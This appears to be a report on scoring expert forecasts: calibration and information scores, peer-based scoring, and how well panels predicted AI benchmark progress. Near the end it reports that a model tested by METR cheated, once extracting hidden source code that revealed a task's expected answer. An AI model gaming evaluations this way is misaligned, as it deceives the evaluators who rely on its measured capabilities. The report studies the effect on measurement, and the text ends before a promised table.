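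The information score rewards narrowness. For each question the analyst sets a background range, which is the smallest range containing the answer and every expert's quantiles, extended by 10% at both ends. If rₖ is the share of this background range that lies in bin k, the expert's information score for the question is

Σ pₖ log(pₖ/rₖ),

and I is the average over all seed questions. It is zero for an expert who spreads her belief evenly over the background range. Her weight is proportional to C × I, unless C is below a cut-off, in which case her weight is zero. The analyst chooses the cut-off that gives the combined forecast the highest C × I on the seed questions.

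Suppose three experts answer ten seed questions, on a scale where every expert's median is 50 for each question. The correct answers are 30, 32, 34, 40, 45, 53, 60, 66, 70 and 85, and the background range is −10 to 110. The table shows the weights without a cut-off.

| Expert's 90% range | Answers in the four bins | Calibration score | Information score | Product | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
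| 0 to 100 | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.018 | 0.010 | 2.7% |
| 25 to 75 | 0, 5, 4, 1 | 0.68 | 0.517 | 0.353 | 96.7% |
| 37.5 to 62.5 | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 1.110 | 0.002 | 0.5% |

The expert with the narrowest ranges has the highest information score, but her calibration score is so low that she gets almost no weight. Calibration scores often differ by several orders of magnitude within a panel, while information scores usually differ by a small factor. The information score therefore matters mainly among experts who are reasonably well calibrated, such as the first two in the table.

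The organiser then uses the weights to mix the experts' distributions for the target questions. Averaging the experts' bounds instead can give a very different range. If one expert's 90% range is 0 to 1 and another's is 10 to 11, averaging the bounds gives 5 to 6, a narrow range that both experts consider very unlikely. An equal mixture gives a range of about 0 to 11. If the answer is 0.5, the interval score is 91 for the averaged range and about 11 for the mixture's. *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment* (Colson and Cooke, 2017) reports that combinations made by averaging bounds failed the calibration test at the 5% level in 18 of 33 studies.

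Rare harms make poor seed questions because an expert may give zero for all three quantiles of a count. The bins between the quantiles then have no width, so rₖ is zero and her information score is infinite. An organiser therefore has to choose seed questions about larger counts or continuous quantities, even if the target is a rare disaster.

### Propriety in the long run

The calibration score is computed from a whole set of answers, so it can't be proper for one question at a time. Colson and Cooke say the weights form an asymptotically strictly proper scoring rule, provided the analyst uses a cut-off, so an expert does best by reporting her true beliefs if there are enough seed questions.

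Ten questions may be too few to make honesty an expert's best strategy. Suppose the expert who gives ranges of 25 to 75 has a normally distributed belief and is calibrated. If she reports her 80% range of 30.5 to 69.5 as her 90% range, her expected calibration score falls from about 0.44 to 0.36, but her information score rises from 0.52 to 0.73. The expected product of the two scores is then about 14% higher than if she had been honest, and a cut-off of 0.05 hardly changes this. With hundreds of questions, the misreport would push her calibration score close to zero, while an honest expert's would still average about one half. But few experts would agree to answer hundreds of questions, and published studies have seldom asked more than 20.

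### Evidence from past studies

Colson and Cooke compared Cooke's performance weights with equal weights in 33 studies from 2006 to March 2015. Performance weights produced a better combined forecast in all but one study when tested on the seed questions that had set the weights. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects to earlier comparisons of this kind because the same questions set the weights and tested them, and because the measure of success was Cooke's own product of calibration and information.

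Cross-validation addresses the first objection. Colson and Cooke set the weights with 80% of the seed questions and tested the combined forecast on the remaining 20%, repeating this for every possible split. Performance weights had the higher product in 26 of the 33 studies, which would happen only about once in 1,000 times if the two methods were equally good. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) extended the analysis to 49 studies with 530 experts, and performance weights did better in 42.

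The advantage of performance weights came entirely from narrower forecasts. On the test questions, the average calibration score was 0.43 with performance weights and 0.54 with equal weights, while a perfectly calibrated forecaster would average 0.5. Someone who needs a reliable upper bound for a dangerous outcome may not want to give up calibration for narrower forecasts.

The second objection, about how success is measured, calls for a different measure. Colson and Cooke cite an analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues of 75 million predictions on held-out questions, in which the performance-weighted median was closer to the answer than the equally weighted one 74% of the time. This supports the weights but tests only medians. Calleo used a proper score, the quantile loss, in a simulation with eight experts, 20 seed questions and 40 target questions. Without a cut-off, Cooke's weights reduced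 the loss by 16% to 19% compared with equal weights. With the optimised cut-off, the change ranged from a 6% reduction to a 1% increase, because nearly all the weight went to one or two experts. In this simulation, the cut-off that Colson and Cooke need for their proof of propriety removed most of the benefit of weighting.

Individual experts' weights can also be very unstable. A 2018 study of ice sheets used 20 experts and 16 seed questions, which gives 560 ways to choose 13 questions for setting the weights. Eight experts received weight under at least one of these choices, and for seven of them the weight ranged from 0% to 100% depending on the choice. Cooke and colleagues accept that cross-validation supports the method in general but not the weights in any one study.

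They also tested whether experts differ in skill. For each study, they shuffled the answers to every seed question among the panel's experts 1,000 times. If experts differed only by luck, the real panel's average calibration score should exceed the 95th percentile of the shuffled panels in two or three of the 49 studies. It did so in 20. The test shows that an expert who does well on some seed questions tends to do well on the others, but it does not rule out that she was more alert that day or that the questions suited her.

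### Clemen's test and Cooke's reply

Robert Clemen first asked in 2008 whether performance weights would work on questions that had not been used to set them. According to Colson and Cooke, he removed one seed question at a time, recalculated the weights and checked the forecast for the removed question. Performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which is not statistically significant. Lin and Cheng applied the same method to more studies and found a significant advantage in a set of 28 but not in a set of 40.

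Cooke replied that this test is biased against performance weights. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of heads and another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. Weights based on how well each expert's probabilities fit the tosses are equal, so the combined forecast is 50%. If Clemen removes a tail, the remaining tosses favour the first expert by four to one, and the combined forecast for heads becomes

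0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

The removed tail therefore gets a probability of only 32%. Each removed head also gets only 32%, so the method looks worse on every toss than it would on a new one. Over ten tosses, the probability it assigns to the results shrinks by a factor of about 90.

The bias is real, because removing a question that an expert answered badly always improves her record on the rest. Splitting the questions 80 to 20 does not remove it entirely, so the result of 26 wins in 33 may understate the advantage of performance weights. However, Calleo describes a bias in the other direction. The same surprise, such as a general rise in prices, often affects several related seed questions. If some of these questions are used to set the weights and others to test those weights, an expert who happened to anticipate the surprise does well on both sets. Calleo recommends keeping related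 questions on the same side of the split.

### Seed questions that move together

The formula for the calibration score also treats the seed questions as independent, although their answers often have a common cause. In a study of political violence, eight of the 21 seed questions asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. A single surprise, such as a worldwide rise in attacks that year, could make a calibrated expert miss on many of the eight questions.

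Calleo corrects for this by dividing T by a design effect, which is the number of seed questions divided by the number of independent questions that would give the same information. If the ten questions in the earlier example gave as much information as five independent ones, the design effect would be 2. The narrowest expert's calibration score would then rise from 0.0018 to 0.057, and her weight from 0.5% to about 12%.

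Dependence between seed questions can badly distort the original score. In simulations with 100 strongly related questions, 68% of perfectly calibrated experts had calibration scores below 0.05, when only 5% should. In three real studies with 18 to 21 seed questions, Calleo estimated that the questions carried about as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones, although this depends on assumptions about how they are related. Adding more questions of the same kind soon stops helping. If every pair has a correlation of at least 0.25, even an unlimited number carries no more information than about 15 independent ones.

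Across 45 published studies, assuming a design effect of 2 changed the weights by more than five percentage points in 44%, but changed which expert had the most weight in only 9%. The correction made the simulated forecasts slightly worse on average, because the uncorrected calibration scores, though overly harsh, still penalised mostly the right experts. The correction is useful mainly for judging whether an individual expert is calibrated.

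Most experts look poorly calibrated. In those 45 studies, 75% of 453 experts had uncorrected scores below 0.05. In the political violence study, all 15 experts who answered every question scored below 0.001, yet one of them received 98% of the weight because the weights only reflect how experts compare with each other. An organiser should check the calibration scores themselves before relying on the combined forecast.

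### From seed questions to the target

Even with a perfect test on seed questions, we must assume that experts' performance carries over to the target questions. In *Anticipated impacts of Brexit scenarios on UK food prices* (2019), the facilitator wrote seed questions about past changes in food prices, while the target questions were about future changes under different ways of leaving the European Union. An expert who knew how much prices normally vary would do well on the seed questions, but that knowledge might not help her much in predicting the effects of a break in trade with no recent precedent.

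Cooke and colleagues acknowledge that their results might not extend to the target questions if experts' differences come from circumstances particular to the seed questions. Cross-validation can't settle this, because it only checks transfer from some seed questions to others, and checking transfer to the target requires the missing outcome. An organiser can make transfer more plausible by choosing seed questions that require the same kind of reasoning as the target, and by including some whose answers surprised people at the time.

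### Cooke's case against scoring each question separately

An organiser could keep the seed questions but score each range with the interval score, which is proper even for a single question. In the ten-question example, the expert with ranges of 25 to 75 has an average interval score of 70, the expert with the widest ranges has 100 and the expert with the narrowest has 125. The ranking is the same as Cooke's, but the differences are much smaller.

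Cooke opposes scoring questions separately and adding up the results. His main example is an expert who gives each of 100 coin tosses a 50% chance of heads. Under the usual proper rules, she gets the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times or 100 times, so the total does not show that her probabilities were wrong in the second case. But if the coin landed heads every time, a rival who noticed the bias and forecast 90% would get a much better total. A proper score compares forecasters, and checking whether one of them is calibrated requires a separate test. The example also only partly applies to ranges, because the interval score changes when more answers fall outside them.

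In *Comment on Evaluating epidemic forecasts in an interval format* (2022), Cooke applied this criticism to the scores that Bracher and colleagues recommended for COVID-19 forecasts. He calculated the expected interval scores of several ranges for an outcome equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1, where a lower score is better.

| Range | Stated rate | Expected interval score |
|---|---|---|
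| 0.05 to 0.95 | 90% | 0.95 |
| 0.10 to 1.00 | 90% | 1.00 |
| 0.10 to 0.90 | 80% | 0.90 |
| 0.49 to 0.51 | 2% | 0.51 |
| 0.50 to 0.50 | 40% | 0.83 |
| 0.50 to 0.50 | 90% | 5.00 |

Cooke objects that the first two ranges get different scores even though they are equally wide and equally likely to contain the outcome. Cooke also objects that an expert who wants a low score could state a range of almost no width at a low rate, or even claim a 40% chance for a single point.

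The first two scores differ because an expert gets the best expected interval score by reporting the 5% and 95% quantiles, while 0.10 and 1.00 are the 10% and 100% quantiles. The second complaint would be serious if experts could choose their own stated rate. Cooke concedes that his single-point example fails when the organiser requires 90% ranges, as its score of 5 shows. The weighted interval score of Bracher and colleagues also uses rates fixed in advance. With its weights, the 90% range contributes 0.05 × 0.95 ≈ 0.05 to the sum and the 2% range contributes 0.49 × 0.51 ≈ 0.25. An expert can't replace one range with the other because she has to report both.

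Cooke's remaining concern is that a good average interval score does not guarantee that a mixture of experts will be calibrated, so the organiser has to test the mixture as well. For choosing weights with only ten seed questions, the interval score has the advantage that experts always get their best expected score by reporting honestly, while Cooke's product does not depend on units, which matters when one seed question is about dollars and another about deaths.

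### Truth serum and peer prediction

Seed questions test an expert on something other than the target, whereas peer-based scoring uses the target itself but replaces the missing outcome with other people's reports. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) presents its method as one of many such ideas, including Drazen Prelec's Bayesian truth serum (2004).

The truth serum asks everyone to choose one of several answers and to predict what share of the panel will choose each. If x is the share that chooses an answer and y is the geometric mean of the predicted shares, everyone who chose it earns

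log(x/y)

points, and a proper rule rewards the predictions separately. Answers that are more common than people predicted therefore earn points. Suppose 30% of a panel expects more than ten serious incidents next year, when the panel had predicted 20%. Those participants earn log(0.3/0.2) = 0.41 points each, and the rest lose 0.13.

Honesty improves a participant's expected score because people reasonably treat their own opinion as evidence of what others think. Someone who expects many incidents will think her view is more common than people without her evidence would predict, so she will judge her true opinion to be the answer most likely to be surprisingly common. The argument depends on a large panel whose members start from the same prior beliefs, draw the same conclusions from the same evidence and expect each other to be honest. Karger and colleagues cite a study by Frank and colleagues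 in which the method made people more honest in online surveys. They also describe choice-matching, which gives each participant a score that depends on how well the others who chose her answer predicted the panel's answers.

Peer prediction, which Nolan Miller, Paul Resnick and Richard Zeckhauser proposed in 2005, asks only for the answer but requires the organiser to know more. Suppose the rate of incidents is equally likely to be high or low, and each of two experts privately sees evidence that points the right way 80% of the time. If the first expert's evidence says "high", the chance that the second expert's does too is

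0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68%.

The organiser turns the first expert's report into this forecast of the second expert's report and scores it with the Brier score. If the second expert is honest, an honest report of "high" has an expected penalty of 0.22, while a false report of "low" becomes a forecast of 32% and has an expected penalty of 0.35. Each expert therefore does best by being honest if the other is, so honesty is an equilibrium.

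Honest reporting isn't the only equilibrium. If both experts ignore their evidence and always report "high", the organiser's 68% forecast of "high" is always followed by "high", and each penalty is only 0.10. Neither expert can improve her score by changing her report alone. Both do better than they would by reporting honestly, but the organiser learns nothing. The experts don't need to conspire, since "high" might be the answer that everyone expects from people in their field.

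### Reciprocal scoring

Karger and colleagues try to avoid such uninformative equilibria by recruiting forecasters with strong track records. They divide the forecasters into independent groups and ask each forecaster to predict the median forecast of another group. Her prize shrinks as the squared distance between her forecast and that median grows.

They illustrate the danger with three forecasters estimating how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. A lazy forecaster would say 0, a quick internet search would suggest 100 million and serious modelling would suggest 500 million. If everyone earns a prize only when all three agree, any of these numbers can be an equilibrium. But suppose one forecaster always does serious work, the other two know this, and everyone believes that serious work leads to the same number. Then 500 million is the only equilibrium, if the prize is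 worth the effort.

Much depends on the last of these assumptions. Serious researchers often disagree about long-term risks, and a forecaster who expects disagreement has to guess which method her peers will use. Her safest report may then be a conspicuous round number or a well-known published estimate, even if she has found a better estimate.

Their more general model makes the source of accuracy clear. Each forecaster receives a signal that equals the truth plus independent noise, and cares both about the truth and about being close to the average forecast. Her best forecast is

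f = [a × E(truth) + b × E(average forecast)]/(a + b),

where a and b are the importance of each goal and E is the expected value given her signal. Because everyone's signal is unbiased, both expected values equal her own signal, so she reports it. If all the signals are too low by the same amount, for example because everyone relies on a database that misses half of all incidents, the equilibrium is the same and the panel's forecast is too low by that amount. No comparison between the forecasters can detect the error, so the organiser has to assume that the consensus of a good panel is close to the truth.

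Karger and colleagues also discuss how the method could fail if a forecaster thinks her peers are biased, since she then has a reason to copy their bias. They argue that a panel with a good record is unlikely to be biased, but the record comes from resolved questions, so the organiser again has to assume that skill on those questions transfers to the target.

Private information is another problem, because a forecaster scored against another team's median does best to ignore what only she knows. Karger and colleagues recommend large teams that share what they find. If each of 50 people on the other team has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is 0.9⁵⁰, or about 0.5%. But the article will move that team's median much only if whoever finds it convinces most of the team. Without sharing, about five of the 50 would know of it, and the median would barely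 move. Information from inside an AI laboratory is especially likely to be lost, because few people have it and they may not be free to share it.

Forecasters may also collude. Two friends on different teams could agree on a number and skip the research. Keeping teams anonymous makes this harder, as does scoring each forecast against several teams or against randomly chosen people. One advantage of scoring forecasts against each other instead of against outcomes is that an expert can lose points for exaggerating a conditional forecast even if its condition never comes true.

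### When the report is a range

Ranges make peer-based scoring harder. The truth serum counts how many people give the same answer, but two experts rarely give exactly the same range. The organiser could offer a few bins for each bound, such as "below 10", "10 to 50" and "above 50", but this loses detail. For peer prediction, the organiser would need a detailed model of what all the experts know to work out how one expert's range should change the forecast of another's.

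With reciprocal scoring, the organiser must not treat the panel's median as the outcome. Suppose all experts share expert A's belief, so that the honest 90% range is 2 to 9 and everybody's median is 5. If the organiser calculates interval scores as if five incidents had occurred, the honest range scores 7 and the range "5 to 5" scores a perfect zero. The score therefore rewards the experts for reporting their certainty about each other's medians instead of their uncertainty about the number of incidents.

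He can instead compare each of her bounds with the median of her peers' corresponding bounds. He can also mix the peers' distributions and average her interval score over all possible outcomes, weighted by the mixture's probabilities. The honest range of 2 to 9 then has an expected score of 9.0, against 35.1 for "5 to 5". This resembles proxy scoring, in which a forecaster's score depends on how close she is to the crowd's forecast. The blog post *The forecasting proficiency test* recommends proxy scoring as a quicker way to find good forecasters, because telling skill from luck takes about 100 resolved questions.

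Both methods still reward overprecision if the whole panel is overprecise. An expert may expect her colleagues' "90%" ranges to contain the outcome only half the time because they are too narrow, but she still scores best by narrowing hers to match. Shared overprecision is likely, given how often overprecision appears in experiments.

### Reciprocal scoring against known outcomes

Karger and colleagues tested their method on questions that would soon have answers. In early June 2021, they asked 1,284 people recruited online to forecast ten quantities for June 30, such as COVID-19 cases, temperatures and oil prices. For each quantity, participants gave five percentiles, from the 5th to the 95th. The researchers randomly assigned participants to three groups. They told one group that prizes would go to those closest to the actual outcomes, another that prizes would go to those closest to a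 panel of very accurate forecasters, and the third that winners would be drawn at random.

The table shows each group's median forecast error, measured in standard deviations from the average error of the group without scoring. Lower numbers are better.

| Basis for the prizes | Error of the medians | Error of all five percentiles |
|---|---|---|
| Actual outcomes | −0.53 | −0.61 |
| Forecasts of the expert panel | −0.52 | −0.51 |
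| Random draw | −0.34 | −0.32 |

For medians, reciprocal scoring did as well as scoring by outcomes, and both did better than random prizes. The two scored groups spent similar amounts of time on the survey. When the researchers included all five percentiles, reciprocal scoring did slightly but significantly worse.

This second measure is a poor guide to the quality of the ranges, because it adds up the squared distances between each percentile and the outcome. Karger and colleagues give the example of someone whose percentiles for a temperature are 60, 70, 80, 90 and 100 degrees when the actual temperature is 75. Her error is 1,125, but it would have been 125 if she had given 80 for all five percentiles. The measure therefore favours ranges of no width, and a test of ranges would have to use the quantile loss or the interval score instead.

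The experiment also tested the method where it is most likely to work. The questions resolved within a month, participants could look up current figures, and the panel they had to match was known to forecast such quantities well. The experiment shows that people will make an effort to match a good panel, but it can't show that a panel's consensus is close to the truth for a risk that develops over decades.

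In a second study, Karger and colleagues applied the method to questions whose outcomes would never become known. Two teams of a dozen skilled forecasters each predicted American COVID-19 deaths with and without various policies, such as a mask mandate. The teams converged on a ranking of the policies. The researchers consider that ranking plausible in hindsight, but the teams' agreement is only weak evidence that it was right.

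*Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock, 2022) proposes supplementing outcome-based scores with peer-based ones. It suggests using them, for example, for long-range scenarios and for judging which questions are worth asking. This division is sensible because peer-based scores can encourage effort on questions without answers, while outcome-based scores measure forecasters' accuracy on the rest.

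### Early indicators

An organiser with a question about 2040 could also ask experts for ranges on an indicator observable next year, such as the number of near misses. Unlike peer-based scoring, this method uses real outcomes, so the interval score stays proper for the indicator. However, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock warn that good proxies for the long-run outcomes of existential risks are hard to find.

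The organiser has to assume that the indicator is closely related to the final outcome and will stay so. Suppose the two follow a joint normal distribution with a correlation of 0.5. Even someone who knew the indicator exactly could narrow her 90% range for the final outcome by only

1 − √(1 − 0.5²) ≈ 13%.

If the indicator and the final outcome had a correlation of 0.9, an expert could narrow her interval by 56%. Like the share of near misses that turn into disasters, this correlation is hard to estimate until several final outcomes are known. It can also change if a company starts working to lower the indicator without reducing the underlying danger.

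An organiser can test part of the assumption by asking experts in advance how they would change their long-term range if the indicator turned out high or low. Once the indicator's value is known, the organiser can score their forecasts of it and check whether they update their ranges as they said they would. An expert who predicted the indicator badly but leaves her long-term range unchanged should have to explain why.

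## Forecasts of AI capabilities by expert panels

Scores on benchmarks, the sets of test problems researchers use to compare AI models, are a convenient early indicator for AI because new results arrive every few months. Earlier surveys of AI experts often asked questions that nobody could score precisely, and paid participants the same however accurate they were. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), which surveyed AI researchers, warns that its participants have no known skill at forecasting and that the framing of a question substantially changed their answers. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve predictions, instead offers rewards for accuracy, first in a 2022 tournament and now in a continuing panel.

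### How the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel works

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes a monthly survey that began in June 2025. Its respondents include 339 experts from computer science, economics, industry and policy, 60 "superforecasters" (people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting contests), and about 1,400 members of the public.

For numerical questions, the panel typically asks for the 25th, 50th and 75th percentiles. The outer two form a central 50% range, so a calibrated expert's range should miss half the time. The panel scores each percentile by the quantile loss, which is proper. If y is the outcome, m the median and IS the interval score of the 50% range, the three losses add up to

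½|y − m| + ¼ × IS.

This is 1.5 times the weighted interval score for a median and a single 50% range. For a 50% range, the penalty per unit of a miss is only four times the penalty per unit of width.

For example, the experts' median answers for the share of American work hours that generative AI will assist in 2030 were 9%, 18% and 28% for the three percentiles. If the share turns out to be 20%, the total loss is 5.75. If it is 40%, the interval score is 19 + 4 × 12 = 67 and the total loss is 27.75.

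Experts receive $2,000 for a full year of surveys and superforecasters receive $1,000, whatever they predict. There are additional prizes for accuracy and for the best written explanations. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that large prizes for the top performers could encourage more extreme forecasts, even though the scores are proper. They also plan to adjust the scores for each question's difficulty and scale, but left the exact method to a later update. Dividing each score by the spread of the panel's scores on that question would weaken the incentive to forecast honestly, as dividing by a benchmark forecast's score does.

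The white paper appeared in November 2025, before the earliest questions resolved at the end of that year, so it could not report coverage. The Institute does not seem to have published coverage figures since. When it does, readers will need to know which ranges it tested, because the same answers can produce different ranges. For the question on work hours, the medians of the experts' 25th and 75th percentiles were 9% and 28%, while the middle half of their medians ran from 9% to 30%. Mixing all the experts' distributions gave a middle half of 7.3% to 34.6%. An outcome of 32% would fall inside only the last of these ranges.

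The interval from 9% to 30% measures disagreement between experts, not each expert's uncertainty. The mixture of their forecasts includes both, but it can be too wide even if every expert is calibrated. It also depends on a fitted curve below the 25th percentile and above the 75th. An organiser who wants to test experts' views of extreme outcomes would have to ask for percentiles further out.

### The 2022 existential-risk tournament

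The Institute's earlier Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament has more resolved questions. It brought together 169 superforecasters and experts between June and October 2022. Participants first forecast alone, then debated in separate groups of superforecasters and experts, and later in mixed groups. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) explains that the organisers promised accuracy prizes for questions about 2024 and 2030, to be paid after those dates. Someone who discounts future money by 10% a year would value a prize eight years away at less than half its amount.

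By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had resolved. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that participants had assigned to the results on four tests of AI: MATH and the International Mathematical Olympiad (mathematics), MMLU (general knowledge) and QuALITY (understanding of long texts).

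| Result | Superforecasters' probability | Domain experts' probability |
|---|---|---|
| MATH score | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| MMLU score | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| QuALITY score | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Olympiad gold-medal performance by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The participants overestimated progress in climate technology, so they were not biased against technological progress in general. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the median forecast was 0.32 million among superforecasters and 0.60 million among experts.

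Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did not beat two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend. Those rules had an advantage because many questions concerned slow-moving quantities or unlikely events that did not happen. Taking medians of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, but the medians still did not beat the trend rule.

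The tournament also tested whether short-term accuracy can help people choose between long-term forecasts. The correlations between participants' accuracy on the resolved questions and their estimates of various risks by 2100 were all close to zero. An organiser therefore can't use this record to decide which participants' estimates of existential risk deserve more weight.

### Other forecasts of benchmark scores

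The researcher Jacob Steinhardt tracked forecasts of benchmark scores from 2021 to 2023, which forecasters gave as full probability distributions. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), AI experts and superforecasters both underestimated progress, and results on the MATH benchmark fell far into the upper tails of their distributions. Steinhardt himself and the crowd on Metaculus, a public forecasting site, were the best calibrated. Superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, were the furthest off.

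A later survey, *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025), had better results. It collected predictions for the end of 2025 from 421 people. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares the survey's median forecasts with the outcomes.

| Benchmark | Skill tested | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench | Machine-learning research | 1.1 | 1.13 |
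| SWE-bench Verified | Fixing software | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench | Cybersecurity | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld | Using a computer | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | Advanced mathematics | 40% | 40.7% |

The median forecasts for RE-Bench and FrontierMath were almost exactly right, and only the Cybench forecast was off by as much as 20 points. The same respondents did worse outside benchmarks. They expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to reach a combined annualised revenue of $16 billion, but the actual figure was $30.4 billion.

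This does not show that forecasters had learned from the earlier tournament. The new respondents forecast about one year ahead instead of two or three, and half of them expected machines to outperform humans at every task by 2030. Many also had better information than others, because OpenAI announced its o3 model while the survey was open, between November 30, 2024 and January 20, 2025. The model raised the best FrontierMath score from 2% to 24%, which made the question much easier to answer in January than in early December.

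### A wrong median or a narrow range

These records mostly compare medians with results. That comparison doesn't show whether the forecasters' ranges were too narrow, because a forecaster can be far too confident even with a good median, or suitably uncertain with a poor one. Coverage alone doesn't distinguish a poor median from overconfidence.

Suppose outcomes follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. One forecaster gives 50% ranges of the correct width, but her medians are always 1 too low. Another has the correct medians, but her 50% ranges are only 62% of the correct width. The table shows how often outcomes fall below, inside and above each forecaster's ranges, and each forecaster's expected interval score, where lower is better.

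| 50% ranges | Result below | Result inside | Result above | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25% | 50% | 25% | 2.54 |
| Median too low, correct width | 5% | 32% | 63% | 3.76 |
| Correct median, too narrow | 34% | 32% | 34% | 2.63 |

The forecaster with low medians and the forecaster with narrow ranges both have 32% coverage, but the low medians worsen the expected score by 48% and the narrow ranges by only 3%. A panel that scores 50% ranges therefore gives its members a strong reason to improve their medians and little reason to widen their ranges. An evaluator can find out which fault a forecaster has by counting the outcomes above and below the ranges separately.

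We can do a rough version of this check by treating the tournament's probabilities as the chance of a result at least as good as the one that occurred. A result would then lie above a group's central 50% range if the group gave it a probability below 25%, and above the 90% range if the probability was below 5%. All four results would lie above the superforecasters' 50% range, but only the Olympiad result would lie above their 90% range. The experts' 50% range would miss the MATH and Olympiad results, and their 90% range would contain all four. These are group figures, so they do not give the coverage of any participant's own ranges.

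### Two forecasts for 2026

In late 2025, the panel forecast the best AI score on LiveCodeBench Pro (Hard), a benchmark of difficult programming problems. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that the median expert expected 14% in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. Soon after the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33%, so the result for 2026 will be at least that high.

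The median was clearly too low, but the size of the error partly reflects how few problems the benchmark had. A reader commented under the post that the hard set contained 15 problems and that GPT-5.2 had solved five. Each problem therefore accounted for almost seven percentage points of the score. A model that solves such problems 14% of the time has about a 5% chance of solving at least five out of 15. If four such models tried independently, there would be about an 18% chance that at least one reached 33%.

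Any question about the best score is biased towards high results. The panel forecast when an AI system would match superforecasters on ForecastBench, a benchmark of forecasting accuracy. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) quotes a participant who pointed out that, with enough evaluations, one system would pass by chance. If each test gave a system a 1% chance of passing by luck, 130 independent tests would have a 73% chance of producing at least one pass.

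The panel's forecast for METR's time horizon has the same form. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, gives them software tasks and estimates how long each task takes a human expert. *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures. A model's 80% time horizon is the task length at which its curve predicts success 80% of the time.

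Between April 20 and May 11, 2026, the panel forecast the longest 80% horizon that any model would reach by the end of the year. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports median forecasts of 3.4 hours for experts, 3.5 for superforecasters and 3 for the public. The longest horizon when the survey opened was 1.5 hours. On May 8, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, which exceeded the public's median and came close to the other two with more than seven months left in the year.

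The experts' median implied that the horizon would double in about 216 days, counting from the survey's opening. METR (2026) had estimated a doubling time of 131 days since 2023 for the 50% horizon, and describes the 50% and 80% trends as very similar. Extending that trend from 1.5 hours gives about 5.8 hours by the end of the year, so the experts expected slower progress than the trend implies. The final result is not yet known, and METR's chart still had no newer measurement in August 2026.

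Neither of the Institute's posts gives the experts' 25th and 75th percentiles for these forecasts, so readers can't tell from them whether the ranges were too narrow. Early results are also misleading, because a forecast of the best score by December can be proved too low in May but can't be proved too high until the year is over. Even if half of all such forecasts were too high, every early result would show that forecasters had underestimated progress. An evaluator should wait for the closing date before including any of them in a record.

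The same caution applies to individual forecasts. In January, Ajeya Cotra, an AI researcher who came third in the 2025 survey, forecast what the 50% horizon would be at the end of 2026. About a month later, in *I underestimated AI capabilities again*, she wrote that her forecast already seemed much too conservative. This is useful evidence about her median, but if her median had been too high, she could not have found out so early.

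### Many questions with one trend

Underestimating four tests of AI sounds like strong evidence against a group of forecasters, but the four results may share a cause. Suppose again that the tournament's probabilities are chances of results at least as good as those that occurred. If the four results were independent, the superforecasters' probability of seeing all of them would be

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003,

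or about 1 in 32,000. If a single underlying rate of progress determined all four, the probability could be as high as the smallest of them, 2.3%. In an intermediate case, where the results are jointly normal on a suitable scale and each pair has a correlation of 0.7, it is about 1%. This is still a poor result for the superforecasters, but not an almost impossible one.

Epoch AI notes that scores on the five benchmarks in the 2025 survey are quite strongly correlated, perhaps because they reflect the same general capability. If the forecast errors on any two benchmarks have a correlation of 0.5, the five provide as much evidence as 1.7 independent questions, and no number of such benchmarks would provide more evidence than two. Having 421 respondents does not increase the number of independent questions, since they all predicted the same five results.

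The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel covers a wider range of questions, including investment, employment and electricity as well as benchmarks. But faster progress in AI would probably raise many of these quantities together. By the earlier sample-size calculation, an evaluator would need about 67 independent questions to distinguish 35% coverage from 50%. If every pair of questions in a survey wave had a correlation of 0.3, even hundreds of questions would provide little more information than three independent ones.

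Repeating the survey over several years would help more than adding benchmarks to one year's survey, because each year brings some new surprises. Organisers could also ask about differences, such as which of two benchmark scores will improve more. These questions would depend less on the shared trend, because a general acceleration would affect both scores, but they would also be less useful for measuring how fast AI is improving overall.

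### When cheating determines the outcome

A forecast of a time horizon is hard to score when the evaluators can't settle on one result. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested the same way. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours. Counting cheating as success gives more than 270 hours. Discarding the attempts that involved cheating gives 71 hours, but leaves no data for several of the longest tasks. METR does not consider any of these figures a robust measurement.

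Suppose one forecaster gave a 90% range of 6 to 48 hours for this horizon and another gave 24 to 400. The table shows their interval scores on the ordinary and natural-log scales. Lower scores are better.

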